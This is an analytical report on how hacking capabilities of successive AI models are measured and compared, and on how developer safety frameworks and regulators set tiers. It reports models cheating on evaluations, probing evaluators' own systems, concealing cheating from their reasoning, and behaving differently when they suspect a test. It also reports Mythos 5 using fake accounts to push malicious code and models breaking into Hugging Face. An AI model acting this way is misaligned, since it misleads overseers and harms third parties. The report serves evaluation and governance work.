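A grader can also count a success that the model achieved by cheating. AISI checked its hacking tests for cheating, such as looking up solutions online, attacking systems outside the task or probing the test software for the answer. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one case, testers had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

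More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, so the direction of the error depends on which two models a tester compares. Asking the models is little help, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention it in their chain of thought. AISI instead uses an automated monitor and has people review the transcripts before it publishes a score. Evaluators often lack the time to do this before a release. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

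### Unequal budgets and tools

Models generally do better with more time, tokens or attempts, so a score means little unless the reader knows those limits. On ExploitGym in July, Sol's longer time limit accounted for nearly half of its 18.6-point lead over GPT-5.5.

Giving the older model more attempts can hide progress. A model with a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 75 tries and about a 98% chance in 200. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 tries and Gemini 2.5 Flash 200. Gemini 3 Pro also had extra tools, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they made up for its fewer tries.

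AISI handles budgets better by plotting progress through "The Last Ones" against the number of tokens used. Every model it tested kept getting further as its budget grew. The gap between two models can depend on the budget at which testing stops. Suppose an older model gains three steps whenever its budget grows tenfold, and a newer one gains five. If the newer model is two steps ahead at one million tokens, it will be six steps ahead at 100 million. A small budget would therefore understate how much the newer model has improved at the long operations that worry developers most.

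The chart can still mislead because AISI gave the models different numbers of runs and different token budgets. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.5 had 15 runs of up to ten million but only five of up to 100 million, and GPT-4o had none beyond ten million. Comparing the endpoints for GPT-4o and Mythos Preview would mix the difference between the models with a tenfold difference in token budget.

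Giving both models the same limit can also be unfair. OpenAI's cap of 300 turns limited Sol's performance on the newer version of ExploitBench, and a model that needs fewer turns would reach such a cap less often. To measure how much better its new model is, a developer should give both models the same budget, preferably at several budget sizes. To place the new model in a tier, the developer should use the largest budget a serious attacker could use, regardless of the earlier model's budget.

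### Later improvements in elicitation

Testers also get better at elicitation between one release and the next. They write better scaffolds, find more effective prompts and learn which tools a model needs. If A is the best score a model could achieve and u is the amount by which testers fall short of it, the measured gain between two generations is

(A_new − A_old) + (u_old − u_new)

When elicitation improves, tests understate the new model's capability by less than they understated the old one's, so part of the increase in scores comes from better testing. Suppose a model scored 70 with last year's tools and its successor scores 83 with this year's. If the older model would score 79 with this year's tools, only four of the 13 points come from a more capable model, and the other nine come from better tools. This correction makes the new model's advance look smaller, but it also means that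 if the risk threshold was 80, the older model was only one point below it when its developer considered it safely clear.

Testers can also underestimate a new model if they know the older model's behavior well but have had only a few days with the new one. This is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the developer could then place it in too low a tier.

How much ability testers miss varies by subject. Extra training raised gpt-oss's biology scores substantially but hardly changed its hacking scores. It probably improved hacking more in GPT-6 Cyber, Astra's successor in security work, which scored about six points above Astra on ExploitGym. OpenAI lists further training, longer runs and different scaffolds among the ways someone might get more out of Astra than OpenAI's own tests did. A developer can measure part of this effect by retesting the predecessor with the new tools. It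 should also reconsider the predecessor's tier if the new score warrants it, since the older model is often still on sale.

### From separate tasks to defended networks

Most hacking tests measure one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many steps to work in succession. A small difference between two models' scores on these tests can therefore mean a large difference in how often they complete an attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one 95% of the time but can't retry a failed step, it completes the whole attack about 19% of the time. A model that completes each step 98% of the time completes the whole attack about 52% of the time.

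Real models can retry a failed step, so the true difference may be smaller. Active defenders also change the result, because a retry that has no consequences in a test may alert them on a real network. Tests without defenders overstate how dangerous both models are, and can also overstate the gap between them if the newer model has improved at everything except staying hidden. Astra fits that description in Irregular's results, where its average evasion score was only one point above Sol's.

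Tests of whole attacks on defended networks address both problems. AISI has been building such tests, and it also planned to track how well AI finds weaknesses in real systems, where no test designer has decided what the model will face.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. In December, the UK institute AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

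Awareness of being tested affects tests of ability much less than tests of behaviour. If testers ask a model to write an exploit and the exploit works, the model has the skill, whether or not it recognised the test. A model could deliberately underperform, which would make its score too low and might put it in too low a tier. Tests of behaviour measure what a model chooses to do, which can change if the model believes it is being watched. The 96% figure therefore casts more doubt on how rarely Mythos 5.2 misused credentials in a sandbox (3.1% of scenarios) than on how often it rediscovered known flaws (89.6%).

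A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In Astra's system card, OpenAI similarly distinguishes between a model that reasons about how it will be graded and one that acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

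If two generations of a model are equally likely to suspect a test and respond to that suspicion in the same way, the comparison between them can be sound even if both measured rates are wrong. The comparison can mislead when one generation suspects tests more often than the other. Suppose two models each break a rule in 20% of cases when they don't suspect a test and in 2% when they do. If the older model suspects a test 40% of the time and the newer one 90% of the time, their measured rates are 12.8% and 3.8%. The newer model appears to break the rule less than a third as often, but the two would act identically in ordinary use, with no suspicion of a test. With awareness at 35% and 43%, as in Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, the measured rates would be 13.7% and 12.3%, so the error in the comparison would be much smaller.

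A small experiment suggests that models can also differ in how they respond to awareness of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Fable 5.1 took the shortcut | Fable 5.2 took the shortcut | Apparent improvement |
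|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The line doubled the apparent improvement from one generation to the next. The result comes from a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also exploited the scoring on a different task that nobody had designed to invite it, and peralice had the impression that it overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

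Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling a model it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's line, which mentioned behaviour as well as the benchmark, had such an effect on Fable 5.2.

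The same question arose after an incident in July 2026. During an AISI hacking test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The test results can't show which explanation is right without a measurement of how much awareness changes each model's behaviour.

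One way to get that measurement is to add and remove clues that a model is being tested, for both the new model and its predecessor. Another is to make the test more realistic, and UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which companies use models. A third is to examine the model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to these because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. OpenAI has begun tracking the difference between tests and real use directly, which avoids guessing what the model believes but only works once people are using the model.

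Until such measurements are routine, bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well, while a model that misbehaves because it thinks its surroundings are simulated may be wrong. When AISI recreated the July incident, Mythos 5 often decided on poor grounds that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also often attacked when, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in models from other developers and advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

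## How the developers' rules differ and who checks them

Each developer writes its own rules, so two companies that got the same scores from the same hacking tests on the same model could still have different obligations. METR lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI (now SpaceXAI). The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.1 of Google's and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

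| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines a tier | Written thresholds for High and Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | CCLs for weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and AI research; TCLs for weapons and for stealth | Thresholds for known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by the model and automated research; none for hacking |
| What triggers reassessment | A new frontier model, a major change in how people can use a model, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update | The first outside release of a new frontier model, or later gains that could undermine the case for accepting its risk | The calendar (every three to six months), or a model significantly more capable or risky than those already analysed |
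| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body that the framework does not name | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Before internal use | At High, security controls, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour for some cyber-capable models; at Critical, safeguards during development | Protection against theft; a risk review only for high-risk uses of models that reach a research or stealth level | No fixed list of safeguards; Risk Reports explain the decisions |
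| Before release | A Safeguards Report that satisfies the company's leadership | A risk review at a TCL or CCL, with a safety case at a CCL | ASL-3 protections or better against weapons misuse |
| What the company publishes | Tests, results, reasons for release and, from High upwards, safeguards | Model cards and safety reports; Google also aims to tell governments about a serious CCL risk it has not mitigated | Risk Reports that disclose where Anthropic has redacted them |

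The rules differ most before release. Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff could use a model without a risk review even if it had reached the cyber CCL, as long as its parameters were secure. Google reviews high-risk internal uses only if the model also reaches the TCL for "stealth and situational awareness", the level at which Google can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. It may then add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which suggests that hacking ability alone is reason enough for such a review.

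Neither Google nor Anthropic promises its strictest protections. For models that automate AI research, both recommend security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, but Google says the whole field must adopt this standard, and Anthropic says it can't commit to it alone.

### What the industry agrees on

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include all three companies. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that members' frameworks typically use variations on two thresholds. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it carries out a whole attack without human help. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step, but they place it at different levels.

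| Company | Threshold that covers new, unknown flaws |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Its only listed threshold: a moderately skilled person can find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Microsoft | High, the third of four levels: a low- to medium-skilled attacker gets meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, for example through new zero-day exploits |
| Meta | The second of three: automated, reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them |
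| OpenAI | Critical: zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help |

Developers can therefore use the same tier name to mean different things. Microsoft's Critical level includes models that meaningfully help a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws. Claude Mythos Preview came close to this description when it produced a working exploit overnight for engineers with no security training. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do without help, so a novice's success with the model would not be enough to reach it.

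In January 2026, Meta defined its levels by harmful outcomes. The first was an automated takeover of a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, which resembles what GPT-6 Astra did in the UK institute's Zero Energy test. The third was widespread economic damage from scams, whereas OpenAI leaves routine phishing out of its framework.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help, and that this makes their ratings hard to compare. It also finds little agreement on what counts as security "best practice", and says it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. The agreement it did find was also short-lived. The report took Anthropic's entry on hacking from version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced eleven days later with one that has no such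 entry.

The Forum suggests that a developer could use training compute to pick out models worth examining, then test each one against a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially. The developer would use this comparison to decide whether a model needs a closer look, and a separate threshold to assign its tier.

### Taking rivals' models into account

All three companies allow themselves to consider what rivals have already released. OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

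- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Google has no separate clause on rivals' models, but they are one factor in its review of residual risk. If another public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low. It may also accept weaker protection against theft for a model if less secure public models are at least as capable. Its framework doesn't require a public announcement for either step.

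Anthropic requires more explanation. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by what rivals are doing, it must describe in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the report.

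The argument for such clauses is that safeguards reduce risk only if attackers have no easy alternative. If anyone can download a model that writes exploits equally well, a company that blocks exploit writing in its own model stops few attacks but still hinders defenders.

The objection is that each company can justify weaker safeguards by citing the least careful one, so standards fall across the industry. OpenAI wrote its third condition to avoid such a "race to the bottom", but the condition sets no fixed minimum. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the UK institute's hacking tasks, and nobody can monitor private copies of it, so almost any safeguard on a closed model would be more protective.

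OpenAI's first condition therefore matters most, and companies could meet it repeatedly while the total risk grew. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk of a severe attack by 3%, an increase a company might reasonably consider not meaningful. Together, the ten releases raise the risk by about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34).

The condition would still prevent some uses of the clause. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, so OpenAI could plausibly argue for lighter safeguards on some models rated High, but not on GPT-6 Astra, which took over a network that K3.1 Pro never took over.

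Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it has strong evidence that the protection is significantly better and could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It doesn't promise to delay a release in the meantime.

### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, though Anthropic notes that it leaves them flexibility in how they do so. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, written when the law was still a bill, says the frameworks must describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous abilities. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a powerful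 new model and disclose critical incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, said it would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable.

The law requires developers to have thresholds but lets each developer choose its own. The law still affects which risks they cover. For example, Anthropic's framework for complying with it describes how the company assesses and mitigates the risk of cyberattacks, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyberattack threshold.

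OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May. It covers both the California law and the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Under this framework, a risk is systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

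The legal document has a much lower harm threshold than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would be systemic under the legal document but too small for OpenAI's. Even so, nearly the same cyber abilities put a model in a higher tier under both, as Tier 2 largely repeats OpenAI's description of High, and Tier 3 that of Critical. The legal document also covers more kinds of harm, including manipulation of the public, which OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025, but it sets no tiers for manipulation.

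For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI writes a Model Report and updates it if there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A serious incident or a material gain from further training could be such grounds. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers one unnecessary in any of these cases:

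- The model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

The third case gives comparisons between models a legal role, because the developer can be spared some work if a model is found to be as safe as one already assessed. This is sensible for a minor variant, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its document which earlier model it would compare against, so a gradual rise in risk could go unnoticed.

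The six-month check may also come too late to matter. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its flagship after eleven weeks. At that pace, a model would no longer be among the company's most capable by the time its first check was due. The rule about new evidence is therefore more useful than the six-month check.

### Government testers and the US orders

Government institutes in the UK and the US test some models before release, but the developer decides what to do about the results. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released both models. OpenAI's framework promises outside testing of a model's abilities only if the company thinks a release warrants it and testing is "available and feasible".

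Outside testers can still improve a release. SecureBio's findings, for example, led OpenAI to restore GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals on a biology test. Such findings are most useful before the public gets access, but the UK institute's Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra came three months after the model's release.

The US government took a larger role in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and specified that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

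*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that together these steps amount to a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework.

An export-control order is a stronger check than any company framework because the developer can't overrule it. But if the government keeps its criteria secret, developers can't prepare for them and outsiders can't argue about whether a model meets them, as they can with a published threshold.

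### Developers rate themselves

The 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised OpenAI for not publishing the criteria by which its advisory group judges risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's framework assigns duties to the advisory group and the company's leaders but sets no minimum for the staff who do the testing, so it can't resolve the disagreement.

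Anthropic addresses the problem through outside review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But the policy requires a full review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the missing information is important. The trust can also request a review at any time. A separate outside check, about once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right. The August Anthropic Risk Report also includes a review of the company's case that its models pose little alignment risk, but this review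 is hardly independent because Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote it.

Anthropic has also argued for an outside authority. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency with the power to act. Offensive hacking is one of the proposal's four risk categories. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Both proposals accept much of the critics' point, but Anthropic will still judge its own models until a legislature adopts something like them.

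### Vague thresholds

In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that the framework's sections on safeguards don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. He therefore concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The developers reply that precise rules go out of date. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next threshold, and specified how much computation testers should use for elicitation. Anthropic dropped both rules in October 2024 because it did not think the science could support such exact figures. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, since fixed tests might miss new risks or set off false alarms. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

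This is a good reply about test scores, because models saturated two of OpenAI's three original hacking tests within months of the first High rating. But it doesn't fully answer Stein-Perlman, since a company could say how confident it must be in its safeguards without naming any test.

### Rules that companies can rewrite

A developer can also change a rule when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause, and it issued four more versions of its policy by 8 July. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that such frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and Europe. If a law relies on commitments that a company writes, the company can change part of its legal duty by rewriting them.

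Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document. Its board must approve each change, and the company publishes a record of the changes. Not all of them weaken the policy. The April revision, for example, let the trust request outside reviews. OpenAI promises to publish and justify material changes to its legal compliance document within 30 days. Such records let outsiders see when a developer weakens a rule, but don't prevent the developer from doing so.

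Whether Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met can depend heavily on how it is worded. The company revised the threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it had been hard to apply. Under the July version, the threshold is met if Anthropic "observes or expects" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

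Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But the policy's firmest duties, including the full outside review, apply to a model that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed it but no current model has, it is unclear whether those duties apply.

Companies sometimes do more than their rules require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But the pause is voluntary, so the company can end it at any time, and its rivals have no duty to join.

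OpenAI has proposed shared rules to deal with that last problem. Under the plan, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking AI past agreed limits. A company that held back would then be less likely to fall behind the others. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not yet proposed a threshold or said how a developer would pass.
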